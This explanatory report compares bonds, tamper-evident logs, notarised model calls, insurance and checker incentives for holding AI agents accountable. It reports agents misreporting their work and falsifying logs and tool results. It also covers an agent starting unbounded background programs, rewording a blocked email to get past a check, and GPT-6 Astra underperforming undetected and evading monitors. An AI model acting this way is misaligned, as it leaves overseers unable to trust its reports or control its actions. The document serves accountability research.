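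If the provider reveals the model's answer, the clinic can confirm that the answer came from, say, Anthropic's server in reply to a particular request. But the clinic must trust the notary not to help the provider fake a session. It must also trust Anthropic to run the model it names, since the transcript doesn't show what happened inside the server.

A simpler option is a proxy that runs on trusted hardware, passes messages to the model company, and attests to what passed through it. Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with a short request and a short answer.

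| Model | Direct call | Proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The paper's claim that notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones holds for the first message, but by the 32nd only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still below that ratio, and Mistral 3B took nearly eight times as long. The delay grows because each request sends the whole conversation again, so summarising older messages would reduce it. These delays would matter little for an agent that places one order a week, but they would annoy a customer in a live chat.

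The proxy is faster than notarisation but handles every message in readable form, including the provider's password for the model service. Grigor and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in a test agent that trades cryptocurrency. The agent fetched public market data through a proxy and notarised its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a proxy. An attacker who defeats one method can forge the part of the record that depends on it, so the clinic would have to trust everyone on whom any part of the evidence depends.

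Even perfect evidence that a model produced an output does not show that the output is honest. If the model invents two quotes and the provider passes on its report unaltered, every proof will verify. Hu and Rong write that proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment". A provider could also ask the model the same question ten times and show the clinic only the answer it likes best, with a genuine proof attached. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET does not prevent this, and that a provider could reuse an old proof.

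People who favour bonds and logs can also argue that logging causes less delay. Hua and colleagues' signed checkpoints add 49 milliseconds to a tool call, whereas notarising a model call added between half a second and five seconds. But the checkpoints establish less, because their system assumes that the recording software receives true information. Notarised connections could fill part of this gap. If the suppliers publish their prices online, the clinic's contract could require the log to include a notarised copy of each price page, with the provider forfeiting the bond if one is missing. If the agent then invented a quote, a program could detect the breach.

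### Liability and insurance

A bond can pay out only the amount that the provider locked up, and only for breaches defined in advance. A court can consider whatever happened, estimate the loss and order the provider to pay from its other assets. Until then, the provider can use those assets in its business. A company with $50 million in the bank can credibly promise to compensate a dental clinic without setting aside money for each glove order.

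A smaller provider could buy insurance. Suppose its agent causes a $50,000 loss once in every 10,000 tasks. The expected loss is $5 per task, so an insurer might charge $7.50 to cover its expenses and profit. Locking up a $50,000 bond for each task, at the earlier rate of one cent per dollar, would cost $500. The insurer must also hold capital, but it needs far less per task because most of its customers will not claim at the same time. The difference is smaller if one bond covers many clients, as in Hua and colleagues' system. If hundreds of agents run on the same faulty model, the claims may arrive together, and both an insurer and a shared reserve are most likely to run short then.

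Insurance is better suited to mistakes than to cheating. Insurers generally refuse to pay for a policyholder's deliberate fraud, so a provider's policy may not help a clinic that the provider overcharged on purpose. Insurance also reduces what a provider loses by being careless, so insurers inspect policyholders, raise premiums after claims and make policyholders pay the first part of each loss. Having to pay that part deters carelessness much as a small bond does, but the provider doesn't have to deposit the money in advance.

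Supporters of bonds reply that current contracts give up much of the protection that liability offers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* caps liability at twelve months' fees and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data, even in cases of negligence. The exception is the duty to defend and compensate the other side against certain outside claims, such as intellectual property claims over the service. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

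These terms apply between the model company and its customer, which may be the provider rather than the clinic. If the provider copies them into its own contract and charges the clinic $50 a month, the clinic can recover at most $600. For an erased stock database, it might recover nothing. A provider that offered better terms would bear the difference itself, since it could recover little from the model company.

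Claims under these terms are also slow. A customer with a complaint against Anthropic must allow 45 days for informal talks before going to arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in Europe. OpenAI's informal period is 60 days. In Hua and colleagues' system, by contrast, the provider has three days to produce its evidence. Anthropic's terms also rule out class actions as far as the law allows. If a provider's contract did the same and its agent took $90 from each of a thousand clinics, the total would be $90,000, but no clinic would have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

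Those who prefer liability can answer that large customers can negotiate liability caps and legislators can override them. The European Union's new directive on defective products, for example, does not let companies contract out of liability to the individuals it protects. Bonds are capped too. In the earlier example, Hua and colleagues' system would pay the clinic $300, half of what the clinic could claim under a $600 liability cap. For a loss larger than that, the bond's advantage is that the money is quicker and easier to collect. A provider could offer a small bond for quick claims and insurance for losses above it.

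### Matching safeguards to the risk

Hu and Rong's comparison covers six grounds for trusting an agent. They class tamper-evident logs as a form of proof.

| Ground for trust | Example for the clinic | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | An auditor's signed certificate that the agent passed a test | The auditor may be careless, and the certificate may be out of date |
| Claim | The agent's own description of its skills | Nobody has verified it |
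| Proof | A notarised model call or a tamper-evident log | It can be costly, and a harmful action can pass |
| Stake | A bond | Someone must detect the breach, and wealthy providers have an advantage |
| Reputation | Ratings from other clinics | It builds slowly, and false reviews or new identities can distort it |
| Constraint | A card with a $2,000 limit | The agent becomes less useful, and may escape the limit |

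Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is sufficient. This only partly supports treating bonds and logs as secondary, because they also want proofs and substantial bonds before an agent takes any high-impact action. They analysed protocol designs and earlier research but ran no experiments, so their comparison shows how each mechanism can fail but not how often.

Hu and Rong propose four levels of protection. An agent that only reads public information can rely on claims and certificates. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions, lasting receipts and a small refundable bond. Above that level, they would require strong proof of execution, such as attestation or zero-knowledge proofs, and a bond or insurance large enough to cover the worst loss. Where lives are at risk, they add human approval and limits that nobody can override.

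If the supplier accepts returns, the glove order can be treated like the small payments, so the clinic would use a bond and a log but could do without special processors. For a task that could lose the clinic $50,000, insurance would probably be cheaper, if an insurer would cover the kind of loss the clinic fears.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for finding and trusting agents, also ties the level of protection to the value at risk. Its examples range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. Developers can choose among client feedback, reruns of the work by others with money at stake, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware. Hu and Rong point out that these protections remain optional unless the other party insists on them. A clinic that hires an agent without asking for any of these checks may get no protection from the standard.

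## Whether the record shows what the agent did

The fairness of a payout based on a log depends on what the log contains. Hashes and signatures let the clinic confirm that nobody has changed an entry since the recorder wrote it. But an unchanged log can still omit an action, contain an entry that was false from the start, or describe a real event in too little detail to decide whether it broke a rule. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other two.

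### Missing, false and inconclusive entries

An agent can act outside the log by starting a process that then runs on its own. Suppose the clinic's agent writes a small program that checks glove prices every night and reorders when stocks are low. The harness logs the command that starts the program but not the program's purchases, because they never pass through the harness.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did something similar on a smaller scale. A researcher asked it to keep writing the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the setup was complete. A log of its tool calls would contain the commands that launched the programs but not the changes the programs then made.

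Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events it receives but can't ensure that it receives every event.

An agent can add false entries most easily when it keeps its own log. It can write "supplier B quoted $1,910" without contacting supplier B, and the hash chain will then preserve the false entry. Moving the log into the harness makes this harder, but the harness copies whatever a tool returns. If supplier B's website shows last year's price, so will the log. An intruder who controls the machine can feed the recorder false data, and an agent may do so too. Hua and colleagues recount that agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified transcripts by altering what their tool calls had returned.

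An entry can also be true and still not settle the dispute. Suppose the manager approves the agent's request to run a shell command that deletes everything in a folder called "old quotes". She doesn't know that "old quotes" is a shortcut to the folder of current invoices. The log accurately shows the exact command, her approval and a message that the command succeeded, but it doesn't show that the invoices are gone.

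Even with a list of the deleted files, an adjudicator would have to decide what the manager had agreed to. She approved the command, but she would never have approved deleting the invoices. A rule against "deleting files without permission" doesn't settle whether approving the command counts as permission to delete them.

### What an audit needs

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor can reach a defensible verdict only if the log shows what the agent did, in what context, whether this complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Tamper-evidence provides only the last of these, but the other four are worthless without it.

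If the log lacks a field that the rule depends on, the verdict is "undecidable". For example, if the clinic requires its agent to choose the supplier with the lowest total cost, but the log has a field for the price of the gloves and none for delivery charges, nobody can apply the rule, however many entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they admit is not a deep result. As a consequence, whoever designs the log determines which claims can succeed before the agent places its first order.

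A log can easily omit context. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, an automatic check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the approval and the sent email shows no sign of a problem. If it also includes the blocked attempt, an auditor can ask whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

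A log can also fail to show who was responsible when several agents work together. It may show which agent contacted an outside service but not which agent had given it the task. For example, the software that Nian and colleagues tested, which screens tool calls before they run, records the agent that made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

Their framework covers only rules that a machine can check. This excludes a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because deciding what could identify someone takes judgement. Writing such a rule as a program may only shift the disagreement to how the program should define it. On ClawsBench, the test with simulated office tasks, Hua and colleagues' updated system raised five false alarms in 51 runs. In all five, the program applied a rule more literally than the language models that labelled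 the runs did.

### Agents that misreported their own work

In a study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts and file storage and could run commands. In several cases, an agent's report contradicted the state of the system.

A researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it wiped the email setup on its own machine and claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner then opened the account on the mail company's website and found the email still there.

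A tamper-evident log would probably not have exposed this. It would have contained a command to reset the email software and a message that the reset had worked, and both entries would have been accurate. To discover that the email had survived, someone had to know that the mail company kept its own copy and check it.

In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had published their name and pressed it to erase what it had stored about the people it had named. Ash removed names, addresses and research descriptions from its memory file and daily logs, and said that "the record is gone". But it still had access to the conversation in the current session, and in a separate chat it acknowledged knowing the researcher. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it.

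Ash edited the daily logs even though they were supposedly append-only, meaning that entries could be added but not changed. It could do this because it had permission to modify any file in its workspace. Another agent, Mira, said it would refuse a certain researcher's future requests for file access, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting note of this policy in its memory files.

These cases prove that agents misreport their work, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and had given the agents far more freedom than the makers of OpenClaw, the underlying software, recommend. Shapira and colleagues don't claim that Ash meant to deceive anyone. Several of its statements were defensible individually but misleading together. The practical danger to the owner is the same whether or not the agent meant to deceive, because a false report of success becomes the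 basis for later decisions.

### What outside evidence can add

The first improvement is to put the recorder where the agent can't write to it. Many harnesses send every tool call through one shared piece of code, so a recorder placed there can capture each tool's name, inputs and reported result without changes to the individual tools. Hua and colleagues connected their recorder to the OpenClaw harness with a 543-line adapter and to the Hermes harness with a 217-line one. But some agents in *Agents of Chaos* had administrator rights on their machines. An agent with those rights could alter a recorder on the same machine, so the recorder, or at least its output, has to be kept elsewhere.

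A recorder installed by the provider prevents the agent from inventing entries directly, but it doesn't capture purchases made by a program running in the background. It also relies on the provider to install it properly. Attested hardware could show that the provider ran the agreed harness, but not that every tool was connected to it.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes producing a certificate for each action when the system decides whether to allow it, so that auditors don't depend only on records assembled afterwards. This would make it harder to invent an approval after a dispute begins. But a certificate produced before a shell command runs could not show what the command deleted.

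A second kind of evidence is a receipt signed by the other party to a transaction. If the clinic's contract requires three quotes, each signed by the supplier that gave it, the agent can't make up two of them unless it obtains the suppliers' signing keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend something similar when one company's agent delegates work to another's. The first company signs a statement of what the second may do, so neither can later misrepresent the instructions.

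Receipts prove that something happened, but they are poor evidence that nothing else did. An agent that asked five suppliers for quotes and preferred the third-cheapest could discard the two lowest and submit the other three, all genuine. A missing receipt is also ambiguous, because the supplier may never have received the request or may not sign quotes. And a supplier can truthfully sign a quote for gloves it doesn't have in stock.

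The clinic can also compare the log with evidence from outside it. A bank statement would show the $90 discount club even if the log omitted it, just as the mail company's website showed the surviving email. For the deleted invoices, the harness could list the folder's contents before and after the command. Agent Flight Recorder has a separate field for such effects, which can hold both the change in a system's state and the result the tool returned.

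If the agent handles the manager's email and downloads her bank statements, it could alter this outside evidence before she sees it, so she has to get the statements from the bank herself.

A comparison of final states also misses breaches that leave no lasting trace. An agent can read patient records and send them elsewhere without changing the database. It can also reach the right result by breaking a rule. The customer-service benchmark τ³-bench originally checked the database after each conversation, along with some task-specific requirements, but this did not establish whether the agent had followed every policy. For example, an agent might cancel the correct order without first getting the customer's confirmation. If two people and an agent can all edit the stock database, you can't tell from a wrong figure who entered it.

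Finally, software can look for gaps in the log's numbering. If entries 41 and 43 are present but 42 is missing, somebody has removed or lost a record. Agent Flight Recorder can detect missing batches in a similar way. But an action that never reached the recorder never received a number, so it leaves no gap.

Nian and colleagues describe the same difficulty for stages of a task. If the log contains no approval step, an auditor can't tell whether nobody asked for approval or nobody recorded it. They suggest the software might mark the start and end of each stage. A "purchase started" entry with no matching "purchase finished" would then show that something was missing. This would help with crashes and interrupted tasks, but an agent that buys something through an unrecorded route would produce neither marker.

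When the log is gone, an auditor may still be able to tell which agent wrote a piece of text. Nian and colleagues report a method that hides a statistical signal in the words a model chooses, which an auditor can read with the right key. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. After the testers removed all the agents' identifiers, its accuracy at identifying agents fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Knowing which agent wrote a false report would help to assign blame, but the method can't show what the agent did or restore an altered record.

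### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text could help in cases that a log of actions can't settle. If the agent contacted one supplier and reported three quotes, its reasoning might show whether it misread a page or made the prices up. The Singapore guidance therefore recommends that developers record how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

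Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of Agent Flight Recorder because it is unstable and private, and because contracts sometimes forbid storing it. The privacy objection seems the weakest, since the recorder can encrypt everything else and reveal it one event at a time. The contractual objection is harder to avoid, because a provider can't promise to keep text that the model company won't let it store.

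Their alternative is to record the information the agent received. If the page from supplier B contained no price, an adjudicator can conclude that the agent's quote was unfounded without reading its reasoning. This won't always work, since a model can also draw on what it learned in training, but it depends less on the model reporting its reasoning accurately.

Recent evidence makes that honesty harder to assume. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published with the model in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The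 Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to without being told. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and its tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

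The trend may continue for reasons unrelated to dishonesty. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work before it writes anything down. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

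Bonds could make logged reasoning even less reliable as evidence, because a provider that loses money whenever its model's reasoning contains an admission has a financial reason to choose or train models that don't write admissions. Logged reasoning is therefore safer to use for investigating a claim than for deciding one. A statement such as "I will invent the other two prices" is strong evidence against the agent that wrote it, but an adjudicator should infer nothing from reasoning that contains no admission.

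### What weak evidence does to a bond

The two conditions for a workable bond let us estimate how good the evidence has to be. The illustrative calculation below combines the clinic's invented figures with detection rates that Hua and colleagues measured, but they did not draw these conclusions.

As before, the provider earns $10 from an honest order, could gain another $40 by cheating, and pays one cent for each dollar it locks up. Measured rates from Hua and colleagues' results for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on τ³-bench can replace the earlier assumptions that a cheating provider has a 60% chance of losing the bond and an honest one has a 2% chance. With the original harness, the system caught 29 of 151 runs with violations (19.2%) and raised a false alarm in one of 12 runs without violations (8.3%).

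No bond is both large enough to deter cheating and small enough for an honest provider to accept the work. To deter cheating, the bond B must satisfy (0.192 − 0.083)B ≥ 40, so B must be at least $368. An honest provider will accept the work only if (0.083 + 0.01)B ≤ 10, so B can be at most $107.

With the updated harness, which logs customers' approvals, the system caught 87 of the 151 (57.6%), and the false alarms stayed the same. The smallest bond that deters cheating falls to $81, and any bond between $81 and $107 works. In this example, no bond could work until the harness logged approvals.

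The result is fragile because it depends on a single false alarm in 12 runs. A standard statistical method puts the true rate between 0.2% and 38%. The other model that Hua and colleagues tested on the same benchmark had no false alarms in 41 runs. Combining both models' runs gives one false alarm in 53, or 1.9%, which changes the result.

| Share of violations caught | False alarms | Smallest bond that deters | Largest bond an honest provider accepts |
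|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2% | 1 in 12 | $368 | $107 |
| 57.6% | 1 in 12 | $81 | $107 |
| 19.2% | 1 in 53 | $231 | $346 |
| 57.6% | 1 in 53 | $72 | $346 |

At the lower false-alarm rate, a bond works even though the system misses four out of five violations. With these figures, the original harness is good enough if fewer than about 3% of honest orders lead to forfeiture, and the updated one if fewer than about 10.7% do. Evidence that clears honest providers can therefore be as useful as evidence that catches cheats. A log that reliably records the manager's permission provides both kinds of evidence.

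A claim that the log can't settle must still be decided for either the clinic or the provider. Deciding for the provider lets more cheats keep their bonds, but deciding for the clinic makes more honest providers forfeit theirs. If one honest order in ten led to such a claim and the provider always lost, the false-forfeiture rate would be at least 10%. That would nearly use up the margin of the updated harness and far exceed that of the original.

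The calculation also assumes that somebody checks every order and that the provider forfeits the whole bond whenever the program finds a violation. In practice many violations would go unchecked, so the bond would have to be larger.

It also assumes that an honest provider's agent follows the rules. Qwen3-30B-A3B broke at least one rule in 151 of the 163 runs that Hua and colleagues labelled. With the updated harness, the system flagged 88 of the 163 runs, so a provider using this model would forfeit its bond on more than half of its orders even if it did not intend to cheat. An $81 bond would cost it an average of about $44 per order, against a profit of $10.

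### Testing logs against hidden breaches

Nobody has yet measured how often a log from a working business would show what its agent did. Nian and colleagues say they have not fully audited a deployed system, and that doing so would require a deployment with known violations, a full set of evidence and someone to evaluate it. They tested the parts of their approach separately, with their own tools and on open-source software. Hua and colleagues came closer by checking whole runs against labelled violations, but the runs were in simulated environments and some of the labels were doubtful.

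A field test could show more about how often the record reveals a breach. With the consent of companies that already use agents, testers could plant small, harmless breaches, such as a $5 purchase from an unapproved merchant, among ordinary tasks. Some would go through a background program that the harness doesn't record. Others would involve false tool results, or approved commands with effects the user hadn't expected. The testers would keep a private list of the breaches, and auditors who hadn't seen it would look for them using only the logs, receipts and account statements that a real claimant could obtain. The results would give separate detection rates for breaches whose entries were missing, false or inconclusive.

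The test would also need many honest tasks, including some that look suspicious, such as an order from a more expensive supplier because the cheapest had run out of gloves. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of honest tasks lead to a false finding, the auditors would have to examine about 100 of them without making a mistake.

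## Who checks, and what checking costs

The bond calculations so far assumed that somebody checks every order, but most clients will have time to look at only some of them.

If the clinic checks a share q of its orders, chosen at random, a cheating provider's chance of losing the bond falls from p to qp, and an honest provider's chance falls from e to qe. The two conditions for a workable bond become

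q(p − e)B ≥ g

(qe + r)B ≤ m

The table uses the clinic's original figures: a $10 honest profit, a $40 gain from cheating, forfeiture rates of 60% and 2%, and one cent for each dollar locked up.

| Share of orders checked | Smallest bond that deters | Largest bond an honest provider accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $69 | $333 |
| 50% | $138 | $500 |
| 10% | $690 | $833 |
| 8% | $862 | $862 |
| 5% | $1,379 | $909 |

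Checking fewer orders raises both limits on the bond, but the lower one rises faster. They meet when 8% of orders are checked, and below that rate no bond works. The upper limit can't exceed $1,000, because tying up that much money costs the provider its whole $10 profit even if nobody checks. If capital cost a tenth of a cent per dollar, checking 1% of orders would be enough, but the bond would have to be about $6,900.

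Becker's extreme policy of few checks and huge fines was cheap because announcing a fine costs almost nothing. A bond ties up money, so a larger bond costs more. Suppose each check costs the clinic $2. Checking every order then costs $2 per order, plus 69 cents for the capital in the smallest bond that deters. Checking one order in ten costs an average of 20 cents per order, plus $6.90 for the capital in the larger bond needed. The total is lowest, at $2.35 per order, when the clinic checks about 59% of orders and asks for a bond of $117. If a check cost $20, the cheapest share to check would fall to about 19%, with a bond of about $363.

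### Why checkers stop checking

The clinic can choose how many orders to check if it does the work itself. Many blockchain designs rely on strangers, who decide whether checking is worthwhile. Loi Luu and colleagues described the resulting problem in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain how it affected Ethereum's miners, the computers that then competed to add blocks to the ledger. The miner that added a transaction collected a fee, but the others had to verify it without being paid. Verifying slowed them down in competing for the next block, and skipping it risked building on an invalid one. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that the effect on Ethereum was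 still small but would matter more as blocks grew.

Paying people who catch cheats doesn't remove the dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) points out that a secure system has few or no cheaters, so checkers have little to gain from costly verification.

Suppose a program earns money by checking the clinic's orders. Each check costs it $2 and always gives the right answer, and if it catches the provider cheating, it receives $50 of the provider's $200 bond. If the provider never cheated, the program would earn nothing and stop checking. The provider could then take $40 on every order without risk. But if the provider cheated every time, the program would check every order, and the provider would do better to stop cheating.

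Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, both sides act at random. If the provider cheats on a share x of orders, a check earns 50x − 2 dollars on average, which is zero when x is 4%. If the program checks a share q of orders, cheating earns 40 − 200q dollars on average, which is zero when q is 20%. So the provider cheats on 4% of orders and the program checks 20%. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves a related result. If checkers report only success or failure, no scheme has an equilibrium in which the party doing the work and its checkers are always honest.

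If the bond doubles to $400 and the reward stays at $50, cheating breaks even when the program checks 10% of orders, so the checking rate halves. The cheating rate stays at 4% because it depends only on the cost of a check and the reward. The larger bond saves the program 20 cents per order in checking and costs the provider $2 in capital.

The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1990 that if police and potential offenders respond to each other, harsher penalties lead the police to enforce the law less often and leave the amount of crime unchanged. This contradicts Becker's framework, in which a larger penalty deters crime because the chance of conviction stays the same.

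The main reply is that Tsebelis's inspector decides each time whether to inspect. An inspector who can commit to a rate in advance can keep inspecting even when no one cheats. With a $200 bond, a firm under contract to check 21% of orders would make cheating unprofitable on average, and a provider that cares only about profit would stop. A larger bond would then let the firm deter cheating with fewer checks. Even without commitment, cheating falls if the reward grows with the bond. If the program always received a quarter of the bond, doubling the bond would raise the reward to $100 and cut the cheating rate to 2%.

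The game also assumes that the provider chooses when to cheat. *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that such arguments weaken if agents are often confidently wrong instead of strategic. In the clinic's case, if an agent broke the rules by mistake on 10% of orders, each check would earn $5 on average and cost $2, so the program would check every order. The dilemma would return if the agent became so reliable that checks cost more than they earned.

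### Random audits and planted errors

A random audit works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which orders the auditor will pick. The provider can send out a checkpoint of its log before a smart contract or public lottery chooses the orders. This also stops the auditor from choosing the easy ones.

Several checkers can divide the work. In *Flow* (2019), a blockchain design that separates running programs from checking them, each checker examines a few chunks of the computation, and together they almost certainly cover all of it. For example, if 500 checkers each picked 2% of the chunks at random, the chance that they would all miss a given chunk is about 1 in 24,000. This assumes that they do the work, but a checker can save effort by approving everything. *Flow* notes that adding more checkers doesn't help, because each has the same incentive to skip the work. It instead requires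 checkers to prove that they hold confidential information from the computation, which they wouldn't have if they had skipped the work.

That remedy suits exact computations. An auditor who reads logs could still skim them and sign, so somebody has to test the auditor. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit to test checkers by planting errors and paying for any errors found. They reject paying for each check, because a checker could collect the money without looking properly. They also reject paying for errors without planting any, because a checker who expects none won't look.

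TrueBit chooses a "solver" by lottery, and the solver prepares both a correct and an incorrect answer to the task. Random bits then decide which one it must submit. About once in a thousand tasks it must submit the incorrect answer, and TrueBit pays it for doing so and would penalize it for refusing. A checker who reports one of these planted errors wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell in advance which tasks contain one, so they have a reason to examine them all.

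In the inspection game, checking paid for itself only once 4% of orders were fraudulent. Planted errors can make up that share without any real fraud, and fewer are needed if the jackpot for finding one is larger. If a check costs $2 and one task in a thousand contains a planted error, a $2,000 jackpot covers a lone checker's costs. TrueBit caps each jackpot at a third of the fund that pays it, so the fund would need at least $6,000.

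Planted errors make checking reliable but not cheap, because checkers still have to earn $2 per check on average. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that whoever orders a computation would pay an extra 500% to 5000% of its cost for verification, so a task that costs $1 to run would cost between $6 and $51 in all. Part of the reason is that TrueBit has to attract at least one checker to every task, even though the prizes are rare and shrink quickly when several people claim the same one. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect that experiments will be needed to settle the best rate.

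TrueBit's designers call the jackpot the system's "Achilles' heel" because people will look for ways to win it without checking anything. Suppose a solver's deposit is 10 ether and the expected jackpot is 1,000. Someone acting as both solver and checker could submit a wrong answer, report it and come out 990 ether ahead. TrueBit therefore requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot. Zhao and colleagues add that nobody in a decentralized network can directly judge whether a checker did its job, so planted errors need additional mechanisms such as reputation systems or votes.

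A group of clinics with a shared auditing firm could manage this more easily, since the clinics would know the right answers. If they planted five breaches among the logs, a firm that read only half the logs it was paid to read would have about a 3% chance of finding all five. The clinics couldn't plant breaches by editing the auditor's copies, because the altered logs would fail the hash check. The harness would have to write each breach into the log as the log was being recorded, for example during a staged order with a cooperating supplier.

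### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When a checker objects to a result, refereed delegation makes the two sides find the exact step on which they disagree, so the adjudicator doesn't have to redo the whole task, which would be slow and expensive. TrueBit's version largely follows a method by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum.

Suppose the clinic's agent adds up eight invoices and reports $1,100, while a checker gets $1,000. Each side has kept a running total.

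| After invoice | Amount of invoice | Agent's total | Checker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| 2 | $80 | $200 | $200 |
| 3 | $200 | $400 | $400 |
| 4 | $50 | $450 | $450 |
| 5 | $300 | $750 | $750 |
| 6 | $90 | $940 | $840 |
| 7 | $60 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 8 | $100 | $1,100 | $1,000 |

They first compare totals at the halfway point, after invoice 4. The totals match, so the error came later. They differ after invoice 6 but match after invoice 5, so the dispute is about invoice 6 alone. The adjudicator adds $90 to $750, gets $840 and rules against the agent.

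Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a dispute over a computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. If the solver reveals ten intermediate results per round instead of two, six rounds are enough. In TrueBit, the solver publishes a Merkle root of the computer's entire state at each point. Anyone who misses a deadline loses. A dishonest solver can't win by giving consistent answers, because its answers must include a step that doesn't follow from the one before.

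Optimistic rollups use this method on a large scale. These layer-2 networks post their results on Ethereum and treat them as correct unless somebody objects in time. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured more than $30 billion in February 2025, and the major rollups allow roughly seven days for challenges. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide to its dispute system, gives a challenge period of 6.4 days and says that anyone who knows the correct result can challenge a false one. Ethereum then checks only the single disputed step.

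*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that the arrangement depends on at least one honest validator who is watching and ready to object, and proposes testing validators' attention at random. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a forum post by a developer on a rival system, argues that attackers with many false identities can also undermine the safety of existing designs or slow them down.

It is hard to find a reliable count of how often anyone has used these games against a real fraud. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected participants to turn to theirs "only rarely, if at all", because the penalties for cheating and for false challenges would be high. But there would also be few challenges if nobody were checking. Disputes can be hard to count even when they do occur. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) describes how Polymarket, a prediction market, settles its bets. Somebody proposes the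 outcome and posts a bond. The first dispute resets the question and opens a new request, and a second can send it to a separate backstop for a decision. Counting only the latest request for each question would miss the earlier dispute.

Rollups have some protection against the verifier's dilemma, because people with money at stake have their own reasons to check. Teutsch and Reitwießner accept that for some uses, each party can bring a verifier it trusts. The clinic's manager has reason to do this, since an unnoticed fraud costs her $40. She has less incentive to check for a breach that harms somebody else, such as a leak of patient data that she may never hear about.

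### Rewards and bonds for checkers

Hua and colleagues' system requires claimants to post a bond, to discourage unfounded claims. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016), an early proposal for dispute games on Ethereum, similarly combined rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms.

The clinic's figures give a rough idea of how large the bond should be. Suppose a successful claim pays $50 and the adjudicator upholds 60% of valid claims and 2% of false ones. A false claim wins $1 on average, so the risk of losing a bond of just over $1 makes it unprofitable. A checker who has found a real breach still gains on average by filing if the bond is below $75. Almost any modest bond therefore works if the adjudicator rarely upholds false claims. If it upheld 20% of them, the bond would have to exceed $12.50. A rival trying to harass the provider might accept the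 loss, so the clinic would want a bond well above these minimums.

Setting the reward is harder when several checkers compete for it. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) separates the cost of inspecting a result from the cost of carrying a dispute through. If inspection costs $2, a dispute costs $10, and a fair draw picks one winner from ten checkers who find the same fraud, each checker pays $2 for a one-in-ten chance of the reward minus $10. They break even only if the reward is at least $30. With 100 checkers, it has to be at least $210, which is more than the provider's $200 bond.

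The result is worse if the network sells first place in the queue, as most public blockchains in effect do. Checkers bid against each other until the winner has almost nothing left after paying for the bid and the dispute, so nobody recovers the cost of inspecting. Lee and colleagues conclude that under those rules no bond, however large, can guarantee that honest checkers break even.

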